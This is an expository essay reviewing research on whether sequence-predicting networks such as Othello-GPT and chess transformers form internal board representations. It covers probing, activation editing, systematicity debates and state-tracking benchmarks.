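Here is an invented example. Half the players in a database are weak and blunder on 20 percent of their moves, and the other half are strong and blunder on 2 percent. Before a game starts, the best estimate for any move is an 11 percent chance of a blunder. If the player then blunders, the probability that they are weak rises from 50 to 91 percent, and the chance of a blunder on their next move rises to about 18 percent. A belief state is a set of probabilities like this, one for each hidden state that the source of the data might be in. If $b(i)$ is the current probability of hidden state $i$, then after the token $x$ the new probability of state $j$ is

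$$b'(j) = \frac{\sum_i b(i)\, P(x, j \mid i)}{\sum_{i,k} b(i)\, P(x, k \mid i)},$$

where $P(x, j \mid i)$ is the chance that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Someone who knows how the source works needs nothing else from the past to predict everything that follows as well as anyone could.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with only a few hidden states. They calculated the correct belief state after each sequence and fitted a linear map from the network's activations to these beliefs. In one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the activations. In another process, some different beliefs lead to identical probabilities for the next token. The activations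 distinguished those too, so the network was keeping information that would matter only for later tokens, which the uniform predictor in cumulative Connect-4 fails to do.

This supports Hinton, but it doesn't prove that every good predictor represents the board internally. The theory describes an ideal predictor, and the evidence that transformers approach the ideal comes from sources with only a few hidden states, where a network can train until it predicts almost as well as possible. For a network trained on random Othello games, the starting position is fixed and the rules are deterministic, so the correct belief puts all its probability on a single board. But the number of possible boards is enormous, and the network never predicts perfectly. In human games, the hidden state also includes the players' skill and plans, which nobody can write down in full.

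*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from goals instead of predictions. It proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals almost as reliably as the best possible agent, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. Roughly, the method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. The first is met if an action has a certain result at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts, and the second if it has that result more than $k$ times. The agent's first step shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent will pursue the likelier one. Repeating the choice with different values of $k$ gives an estimate of the result's probability. The estimates improve as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals. An agent that only has to plan one step ahead need not contain a model of its environment.

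The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment, that the environment's rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also accept goals as instructions. A move predictor meets almost none of these conditions. It sees a list of moves rather than the board, captured pieces never come back, so some positions can't be reached from others, and nobody can ask Othello-GPT to lose on purpose or to take a particular corner by move 30. In a suitably adapted form, the theorem might apply to a game-playing system that could carry out many such requests, but it doesn't cover networks that only continue a record. As in the work of Vafa and colleagues, "contain" here means that an observer could extract a model from the agent's behavior, which doesn't tell us where in the network the model is or whether the network represents it separately.

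### Is the predictor only imitating people who reason?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that predicting what people say doesn't show that a language model has a model of the world. In his view, language models copy people who have models of the world, but don't build one by doing so. He said a language model can predict what a person would say, while a real world model would predict what will happen.

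Chess players choose a move by looking at the board and considering what their opponent might do. Their reasoning leaves regularities in the record, and a network can learn those regularities without repeating the reasoning. This is a better objection than calling the system a parrot, because it accepts that the predictions are good and explains why. *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post about what the Go program AlphaGo implies for language models, discusses a useful example called the Mountain Car problem. A car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill on its right, so it must first back up to the left to gain speed. A model trained on expert drivers will go left at the start because experts do, not because it has a plan. The post itself draws a conclusion more favorable to the model, that it inherits the experts' intent.

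In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) accepts Hinton's description of chatbots but thinks Hinton fails to distinguish people's logical reasoning from their quick associations, which resemble autocomplete. Gelman says he sometimes answers questions by association himself, matching them to patterns he has seen many times. Chess players do this too when they recapture a piece without deliberating. If people can produce sensible answers by association, a network that produces the same answers may have learned only the associations.

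Sutton's contrast between what a person would say and what will happen is less sharp for games than for ordinary text. A book may describe a plan without reporting how it turned out, but a chess record gives the opponent's reply to every move, and each move changes which moves can follow. The record leaves out the consequences of moves that nobody plays. Games made of random legal moves fill many of those gaps and give a network no human reasoning to imitate. Only the rules and the position determine which moves can come next. If a network predicts legal moves well in new games of this kind, imitation of human thinking can't be the explanation.

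The objections are stronger when the question is why a network plays good moves. A network could track the board accurately and still not understand why a sacrifice works, if it had learned only that strong players make that sacrifice in similar positions. Of the four tests in the previous section, it would pass the first, tracking the board, but fail the last, taking consequences into account.

A network trained by imitation can outperform its sources. In an interview with Sana, Hinton described training a network to recognize handwritten digits after making half of the labels wrong. Its error fell to 5 percent or less. If the wrong labels are spread over the nine other digits, the right label is still by far the most common one for images that look alike. Similarly, if 60 weak players out of 100 find the best move and the other 40 make various mistakes, a network that always plays its top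 prediction will play better than most of them. This advantage disappears wherever most players make the same mistake. Hinton thinks that copying moves will never take a Go program much beyond the experts, and he credits AlphaGo's later progress to games it played against itself. His claim is about playing strength and doesn't rule out a network representing the position well.

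## Is there a board inside the model, and does the model use it?

If Hinton is right, a network trained on lists of moves should end up with something like a board inside it. Most of the evidence on this comes from Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained.

### How well Othello-GPT predicts legal moves

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the network, both from random parameters. One learned from four fifths of the about 140,000 championship games the team found on two websites. The other learned from 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. The team then gave each version new games and checked at every turn whether the move it ranked highest was legal.

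| Network | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.01% |

The synthetic set had well over a hundred times as many games as the human set, so the gap between the two trained versions doesn't show that human games are harder to learn from.

To test whether the network had memorized its games, Li and colleagues picked one of Black's four possible opening moves and trained another network on 20 million games that never began with it. On test games that began with that move, the new network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time. Some of the boards in those games may have appeared in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but none of the move sequences had.

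Checking only whether the top prediction is legal is a lenient test. *From States to Dynamics* finds that the total probability the synthetic version gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. So the network isn't quite the exact predictor that Vafa and colleagues describe, even though its first choice is almost always legal.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can also respond to combinations of activations. This table gives the share of squares that the probes got wrong, using the best model layer in each case.

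| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would give the wrong answer 47 percent of the time. A probe does better even on the untrained network, because the network's activations still depend on the moves it receives, and the probe can use some of that information.

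The untrained network serves as a control because a nonlinear probe might compute the board by itself from traces of the move list, in which case its accuracy would not show that Othello-GPT represents the board. But such a probe should also do well on the untrained network, and there the nonlinear probe barely improves on the linear one. The trained network must therefore do most of the computation. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. They were right that it represents the board, but the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong thing.

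### Editing the board

If Jones kept a board beside him while relaying moves, we could test whether he used it by secretly changing a piece and seeing whether his next move changed. An intervention tests a network in the same way, by changing its internal representation of the board and seeing whether its predicted move changes.

In the game from the first section, which opened C4, C3, D3, White is to move and has two legal moves, C5 and E3. If the black disc on D5 were white, White could also play B3, D2 or F3. We can give the network the same three opening moves, change its activations until the probe reads D5 as white, and look at its predictions. The network should now favor all five moves if it uses the information that the probe reads, and still only C5 and E3 if it doesn't.

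The procedure of Li and colleagues was as follows:

1. They gave the network part of a game and let it compute as far as a chosen layer.
2. They changed the activations for the latest move in small steps, each of which brought the probe's reading closer to the board they wanted, with one disc altered.
3. They let the network compute the next layer, made the same change there, and repeated this up to the last layer.
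4. They counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that number of top predictions from the network, and added up the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

The third step is necessary because later layers also take in activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the researchers changed a disc at a single layer and the next layer changed it back.

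On 1,000 test positions, the altered network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The second result is particularly informative because the network could not have learned from its training games what usually follows such a position. It had to apply something like the rule for legal moves.

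Li and colleagues then used edits to find which squares affect a given prediction. In the version trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that make the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as expected if strong players consider the whole board when choosing a move.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the synthetic version of Othello-GPT and asked its activations a slightly different question. Instead of black, white or empty, their probes classified each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. (Later papers usually write "theirs" for "yours".)

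The two ways of labeling a disc come apart even in the short game above:

| Move just played | Player to move | D4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 by Black | White | black, theirs | white, mine |
| C3 by White | Black | white, theirs | white, theirs |
| D3 by Black | White | black, theirs | white, mine |

The disc on D4 changes color with every move but is "theirs" each time, because the player who just moved flipped it. The disc on E5 stays white, so its label alternates between "mine" and "theirs".

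This explains how a linear probe could fail on a board that was there all along. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black exactly when

$$m \times t = +1.$$

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of $m$ and $t$, but not their product. Nonlinear probes can multiply them, which is probably how the earlier ones recovered the colors. With the new labels, linear probes classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes trained to label squares black or white.

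Editing also became simpler. Each probe gives a direction, a list of 512 numbers that can be added to the activations. To turn a disc into one of the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02. Using one fixed direction per square also makes the result much harder to dismiss as a product of the editing method. A critic could say that the step-by-step search of Li and colleagues was powerful enough to find some odd set of activations that happened to produce the right moves.

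*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that this result was not guaranteed, because a deep network can store information in tangled forms that a linear probe can't read.

Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the calculation. Attention in the first layer passes along which squares players have already used, and immediately after this step a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy. Some parts of the attention mechanism use only the current player's earlier moves and others only the opponent's, which fits the mine-and-theirs coding. The network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped.

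Their account of the network has a gap. From about move 30 onward, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so the network may have simpler ways to find the legal moves. Edits to the internal board still changed its predictions at this stage, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The network seems to use the board throughout the game without always depending on it.

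### A chess network trained on human games

Karvonen wanted to know whether a network learns a board this well only from synthetic games. Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, and Karvonen suspected that it had been trained on too few games. He therefore trained two chess networks on 16 million human games from Lichess, one with eight layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

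The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and the smaller one 99.6 percent. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, they scored 64 and 46 percent, counting a draw as half a win. That setting has an Elo rating of about 1300. (Elo ratings measure playing strength from the results of games, and the players in the training data averaged 1690.)

Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares in the larger network and 99.1 percent in the smaller one, compared with about 75 percent in untrained networks. Karvonen followed the finding about "mine" and "theirs" by training one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's.

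He intervened on the network in 5,000 positions. In each, he found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and deleted it from the activations by subtracting the direction for that piece on that square. He then sampled five moves from the network and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

| Larger chess network | Legal with the piece | Legal without the piece |
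|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| After the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The 92.0 percent figure shows that the network mostly stopped moving the deleted piece, but this alone could mean only that the edit made moves from c2 less likely. The drop from 99.9 to 85.4 percent on the original board is more informative because it comes from moves onto squares that are still occupied there, such as a queen going from d3 to c2, where the pawn stands. The edit therefore changed the moves available to other pieces, as removing a piece from a real board would.

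The edits were less precise than those for Othello. Deleting the c2 pawn also made the probe less certain about the other pawns. Karvonen could raise the success rate to about 98 percent by trying many edit strengths for each position and choosing one after seeing the results, so this figure only estimates the best that such edits could achieve.

Estimating the players' strength, which the board doesn't show, also helps the network predict moves in human games. A linear probe on the network's activations could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding the difference to the network's activations should make it predict the moves of better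 players.

In games from the normal starting position, adding this "skill vector" raised the larger network's score against Stockfish from 69.6 to only 72.3 percent. (Stockfish searched under a different limit in these games, so the baseline isn't quite the same as before.) Subtracting it cut the score to 11.9 percent. Adding the vector helped much more when each game started with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7 to 43.2 percent.

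Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like beginners' play, so the network predicts more of the same. His skill probe, which classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low-skill, supports this. On this account, the network was predicting well how a bad game would continue. This is the kind of case Firestone had in mind, where poor performance hides an ability. A change that taught the network nothing about chess brought back much of its strength, so the 16.7 percent understated how well it could play from unfamiliar positions.

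### Seven language models and "unsupervised grounding"

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on Othello moves both from scratch and from a version already trained on ordinary text.

After training on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal top predictions less than 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 34 to 77 percent after only 2,000 games. Pretraining on text often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to 2.8 to 6.2 percent for those trained on the synthetic games and 22 to 37 percent for those trained on the championship games.

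Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that didn't rely on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and which look at squares one at a time. They borrowed a technique from translation research that matches words in two languages without a dictionary. In outline:

1. Take two models and record their final-layer activations as they process Othello games.
2. Train a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, without saying which activations belong together. A separate network tries to tell the mapped activations from the second model's own, and the map improves until it can't.
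3. Pair up the activations that now match best, and use these pairs to refine the map.
4. Measure how similar the mapped activations are to the second model's.

They call the outcome "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board without being given any link between the moves and a picture of the board. Their abstract reports accuracy of up to 99 percent. The similarities they list for pairs of models range from 72.6 to 97.2 percent.

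The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The map connects one model to another, not to a board. Two models could have similar activations because both learned the same statistics about moves. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games such models' top predictions were still illegal 27 to 38 percent of the time. BART and Mistral, the most similar pair, each predicted an illegal move about a third of the time, so their similarity didn't reflect accurate knowledge of which moves are legal.

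Yuan and Søgaard's result shows that what Othello-GPT learned isn't specific to one model design. In the examples they show, the models' representation of a square is closest to that of a neighboring square, which is some evidence that the models encode the board's layout. But "grounding" here has little to do with Harnad's sense of the word, which is about what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for.

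### Information that a model never uses

Interventions are the main reply to the objection that a network may not use what a probe reads, which is why Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both ran them. But the network might still have two copies of the board, one that the probe reads and another that the network uses to predict moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for a spare copy by training linear probes that were 99.4 percent accurate, erasing the directions those probes used from the activations, and training new probes on what was left. The new probes scored 33 percent, no better than picking one of the three answers at random. So there is no second copy that a linear probe can read, though the test could have missed one in a nonlinear form.

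Two findings count against another suspicion, that the probes read the list of legal moves rather than the board. One can often work out much of the position from that list. If the probes did this, "editing the board" would just mean editing the list, and the predictions would unsurprisingly change to match. The first finding is that the best probes are right about more than 99 percent of squares, even though some discs have no effect on which moves are currently legal and a probe that relied on legal moves should often get those discs wrong. The second, from a study of what makes a network's internal state editable, concerns where edits work.

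### Readable and editable

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, kept the network and its training the same and changed the rules of the game. They used four versions of Othello:

- The standard game.
- A game in which players may place a disc next to any disc of their own, and trapped discs still flip.
- The same game without flipping.
- A game with the standard rule for placing discs but without flipping. Every game then fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so the color of a disc depends only on its square.

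They measured how well a linear probe could read the board, with 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one no better than always guessing the commonest content of each square. Then they flipped one disc in each of 1,000 positions and scored the network's predictions with

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the distances between the model's predictions and the correct ones for the original and edited boards, counting only squares where the edit changes what is legal. The index is $+1$ if the predictions fully match the edited board and $-1$ if the edit has no effect.

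The researchers made the edits in three ways. The first uses a linear probe, much as Nanda and colleagues did, and the second uses a nonlinear probe, much as Li and colleagues did. The third uses an inverse map, a small network trained to produce activations from a board. The researchers then overwrite the model's activations at one layer with that network's output.

| Rules | Probe score | Linear edit | Nonlinear edit | Inverse map |
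|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probes read the board most easily in the two games where edits fail. In the checkerboard game, a probe gets a perfect score even on an untrained network, because it only has to detect which squares are full. In the third game, a disc's color does affect which moves are legal, but it never changes after the disc lands, and a probe can recover the board just as well from the move list alone. The network may therefore be able to look up a disc's color in the move list when needed. The inverse map did succeed in this game under narrower conditions. For example, when Brodjian and colleagues fitted it to a single point in the game,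 the index rose to +0.86. They conclude that this network can be edited, but not reliably.

So a probe's accuracy alone shows very little. The results also support the limited version of Hinton's argument from the previous section. In standard Othello, a player flips an average of 2.2 discs per move, and keeping track of them is hard. The network has less need for an internal board when the rules are simpler.

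For the standard game, the linear edit and the inverse map work best after the fourth and fifth of the eight layers and fail from the sixth onward. Brodjian and colleagues infer that the network builds a representation of the board from the moves by the middle layers, then computes the legal moves from it. The failure in later layers is the second reason to doubt that the probes merely read the list of legal moves. If they did, edits should succeed in the last layers, where the network has that list.

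These results each concern a single prediction. An edit to a disc does not automatically last for the rest of the game, because the model makes its next prediction from the unchanged record of moves. The results also come mostly from networks trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues found that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games produces mostly invalid games when even a small share of its moves are replaced with other legal ones.

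### Does the board have reusable parts?

Even if a network has a board and uses it, there is an older objection that this isn't the kind of representation thinking requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are. Anyone who can think that the knight attacks the bishop can also think that the bishop attacks the knight, because both thoughts use the same parts in a different arrangement. They called this feature systematicity and argued that neural networks have nothing that explains it, since a network's states stand for things without being made of parts that stand for things. Distributed representations don't help, they said, because spreading a code over many units doesn't give it the structure of a sentence.

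They accepted that a network could be built to imitate a system with structured symbols, but argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. According to *Systematicity redux*, this means that anyone who offers networks as an alternative theory of the mind must either leave systematicity unexplained or concede that the network runs a language of thought. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford replied that researchers had already made many attempts to build structured representations in networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several more, but says it is unclear whether they meet the challenge.

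The linear probes for Othello seem to leave the network open to this objection. They find 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. They don't show that "D4 is mine" and "E5 is mine" have anything in common. The network could have learned 192 separate facts, without any part that means "D4" or "mine".

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for such parts in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Their method uses an idea that Paul Smolensky published in 1990 as a way for networks to represent structured symbols. Each square $s$ has a vector $\mathbf{r}_s$, and each possible content $c$ has a vector $\mathbf{f}_c$. Multiplying the two gives a matrix that stands for the combination, and the board is the sum of these matrices:

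$$\mathbf{B} = \sum_{s} \mathbf{r}_s \mathbf{f}_{c(s)}^{\top}.$$

Here is the smallest possible example, with only D4 and E5 and no empty squares. Let D4 be $(1,0)$ and E5 be $(0,1)$, and let "mine" be $(1,0)$ and "theirs" be $(0,1)$. After C4, C3, D3, the disc on D4 is theirs and the disc on E5 is mine, so

$$\mathbf{B} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

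Multiplying D4's vector by $\mathbf{B}$ shows what is on the square. The result is $(0,1)$, which means "theirs". The same vector would represent "theirs" on any other square, so it is a reusable part.

The probe learns these vectors, along with a map that produces $\mathbf{B}$ from the network's activations. If each square's vector had 64 numbers, every square could have its own slot, as in the example, and the probe would only be the 192 directions in another form. The researchers therefore used 52 numbers per square and two per content, which forced the squares to share slots. This probe still read the board with 99 percent accuracy, using 56,582 parameters instead of the 98,304 in the linear probes. When the researchers used a standard method to compress the linear probes to about the same size, accuracy fell to 85 percent.

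One of the controls weakens this result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The researchers created a code that gave each of the 192 combinations its own random vector, so the code had no shared parts. The same kind of probe read this code with 99 percent accuracy too. High accuracy therefore shows only that one can describe the board in terms of squares and contents, not that the network represents it that way.

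The vectors that the probe learned for the squares provide better evidence. About 60 percent of the squares with the most similar vectors are neighbors on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounts for 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors are, compared with 24 percent for the random code. The network's activations therefore contain some information about how squares relate, which a list of 192 unrelated facts would lack.

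Lee and his coauthors also edited the board by swapping one content vector for another, and the network's predictions changed to match with almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, they chose the best edit strength for each test position, and edits with ordinary linear probes worked about as well. The edits show that the network uses the board, which we already knew, but not that it handles squares and contents as separate parts, and Lee and his coauthors say they don't claim this.

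The tensor-product probes weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection but don't answer it. Critics can no longer cite the 192 directions as proof that the code has no parts, because the same directions also fit a description that has them. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking about the system's own operations, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT's later layers use one operation for "mine" on every square where it occurs.

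A more direct test of systematicity would be to leave certain combinations out of the training games and then check whether the network can handle them. The checkerboard game of Brodjian and colleagues comes close to this by accident. Any disc on a given square is always the same color, and when the researchers tried to put the other color there, the predictions hardly changed. A person who had watched only such games could still imagine a white disc on a black disc's square. But the result doesn't show that networks can't do the same, because nothing in this network's training encouraged it to represent color separately from position. Training on standard Othello does encourage this, since almost any disc can change color.

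## Does the model keep track when a game leaves familiar paths?

Editing a network's internal board shows that the network uses the board to predict the next move, but not how well it keeps the board up to date after unusual moves. Similarly, a person who has memorized openings can look competent for a dozen moves, then lose track of the game when the opponent plays something odd.

### Two routes to one position

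Chess players often reach the same position by different routes. These two openings put the same pieces on the same squares, with White to move:

- 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6
- 1.c4 e6 2.d4 Nf6

A network that works out the position should treat the two records alike, because the same moves are legal after both, while one that relies on familiar sequences of moves might treat them differently. The full descriptions of the two positions differ only in the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters only for draws.

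Vafa and colleagues built a test on this idea, which they call sequence compression. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two move lists lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, so researchers can test whether a network tracks the state by looking only at its outputs. For Othello, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of them reached by different moves.
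2. Give the network one of the two move lists and sample 30 continuations to the end of the game, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1 percent.
3. Give the network the other list and check whether every move in those continuations is still above 1 percent.
4. Score the pair 1 if all the moves pass and 0 if any of them fails.

Compression precision is the average over many boards. A network could get a perfect score by making the same predictions everywhere, so a companion test, sequence distinction, uses pairs of different positions. Suppose Black plays 2...g6 in the first opening instead of 2...e6. White has the same legal moves either way, so a test of the next move can't distinguish the positions. But after 3.Nf3, Black can play Bb4 only if the e-pawn has moved, because otherwise that pawn blocks the bishop.

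Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest continuations that are legal from one position but not the other the Myhill-Nerode boundary. Let $D$ be all the continuations that are legal only from the first position, and $B$ the shortest ones among them, those that stay legal from both positions until their last move. Let $D_m$ and $B_m$ be the same sets according to the network. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}.$$

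Recall is the share of real differences that the network's predictions reflect, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. In cumulative Connect-4, the predictor that ignores the board has a recall of zero.

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
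| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test is harder on the championship version, which scored 0.00, for reasons that have little to do with the board. In a random game with ten legal moves, each has a probability of about 10 percent, far above the 1 percent threshold. Human players strongly prefer some moves, so many legal ones will be close to 1 percent, and a single move that slips from 1.1 to 0.9 percent fails the pair. The order of the moves can also carry information about human players. People who begin with c4 may have different habits from people who begin with d4, even when their games reach the same position, so a good predictor of human moves should take the order into account. Finally, the boards in the test came from random games, which are familiar only to the synthetic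 version.

One could instead compare activity inside the network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does this for transformers that write out intermediate steps. For two prompts, it divides the number of neurons active after both by the number active after at least one. This ratio should be high if the prompts lead to the same state and low if they don't. This measure avoids the 1 percent threshold, though it would still pick up legitimate differences such as the players' habits.

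### Replacing some of the moves

Legality is a fairer standard for a network trained on human games, because the rules don't depend on players' habits. Vafa and colleagues let both versions of Othello-GPT play out games and sometimes replaced the network's move with a random legal one, which they call a detour. A game counted as valid only if the network never made an illegal move.

| Chance of replacing each move | Valid games, championship version | Valid games, synthetic version |
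|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

The championship version handled replaced moves less well than its 66 percent in the second row suggests, because many of those games had no replacements. If each of 60 moves has a 1 percent chance of replacement, about 55 percent of games will have none, so only about a quarter of the games with at least one replacement can have stayed valid. When the researchers gave each move a 10 percent chance of being replaced by the legal move that the network had ranked lowest, 99 percent of the synthetic version's games were valid, compared with 1 percent of the championship version's.

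Strange moves may not fully explain the collapse. Even on real championship games, 5.17 percent of this version's top predictions were illegal. If the errors were independent, only about 4 percent of 60-move games would be free of them. The network therefore seems to have trouble with many games where someone else chooses the moves, including games by strong players. It does best when it chooses every move itself and can stay close to sequences it predicts well.

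The difference between the two versions makes sense given what their training rewarded. In games between strong players, some moves tend to follow others, and a network can lower its loss by learning those sequences without working out the whole board. Random games have no such patterns, and two routes to the same board are followed by the same range of moves, so training directly rewards the network for treating them alike.

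The synthetic version also had far more games to learn from, so variety may not be the only cause. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train a network on 140,000 random games or 20 million human ones.

The same pattern appeared in models that Vafa and colleagues trained on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. When each turn had a 10 percent chance of being replaced, the model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for fewer than 10 percent of trips, while one trained on random walks gave valid directions for essentially all of them. Yet the random-walk model failed the compression test for half of the states, so a model can handle detours well without always treating equivalent histories alike.

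Both sides of the debate can use the Othello results. A skeptic can point out that the championship version was trained to predict moves and plays complete legal games, and a probe can recover most of the board from it, yet it goes wrong after a few unusual moves. Its success on familiar games was a poor guide to its competence. Hinton's defenders can reply that the synthetic version has the same design and training objective but handles almost anything legal, so prediction did produce a robust model of the game when the data required one. I think both points are correct and together rule out a general answer, because whether a next-move predictor tracks the game depends on what it had to predict in training.

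Random replacements may also miss rare weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity instead generate legal chess sequences designed to make a network predict an illegal move. They call a model sound if everything it generates is valid. One successful sequence proves that a network is not sound, even if it has handled a thousand random replacements correctly.

### Reconstructing the whole position

Legal moves are indirect evidence of what a network has computed about the position. The Chess-World-Model benchmark, which Walker and Lyons published in May 2026, requires the network to output the position itself. After each move in the record, the network must give the 75 facts that describe the position, and its answer counts as exact only if all of them are right.

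During training, the networks in this benchmark received the correct position after every move of about 10 million human games, so they aren't next-move predictors. The results therefore show how well a network can learn to track chess from human games when it is given the answers, but not whether predicting moves would teach it the same thing.

Walker and Lyons tested the networks on 10,000 new human games and on 10,000 games of random legal moves. Random games last much longer, with an average of 328 moves by either side compared with 69 in the human games, so the researchers also cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones. They compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, which update a stored state as each move arrives. These are the scores for the largest networks, with 35 to 43 million parameters:

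| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE (recurrent) | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 (recurrent) | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The designs perform almost equally well on human games. About 17 percent of the opening sequences in the human test also occur in the training games, but the transformer still scored 99.95 percent on the rest, so the networks' results don't come from memorizing the test games. Random games are harder. Every individual move in them, such as g1f3, also occurs somewhere in the training data, but the networks had to apply those moves to unfamiliar boards.

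The score of 97.38 percent complicates the lesson from Othello, because this transformer learned only from human games yet usually gave the exact position in random games of normal length. A network can evidently learn from human games how moves change the board, even in positions that people rarely reach. The transformer had about 70 times as many games as the championship version of Othello-GPT, and it was given the correct boards. A chess board is also easier to update in one respect, because a move usually changes only two squares, while a move in Othello can flip a whole row of discs. We can't tell from the comparison which of these advantages mattered most.

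Small errors still add up over a game. The transformer was exact after every move in 99.6 percent of human games, but in only 76.6 percent of random games of the same lengths and 4.9 percent of full-length random games. In the random games, it was exact about 80 percent of the time after 160 to 180 moves and almost never after 400, though it still had about 96 percent of the individual entries right by then.

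Some of those late errors are in counting moves rather than tracking pieces. The network must also report two counters, the move number and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Gated DeltaNet had all 64 squares right in 87.4 percent of positions from the full random games but both counters right in only 65.9 percent, which largely explains its low score in the table. Human games rarely last hundreds of moves, so the networks probably had little practice with such high numbers. The transformer's errors were more evenly divided, with the squares right in 81.3 percent of positions and the counters in 84.9 percent.

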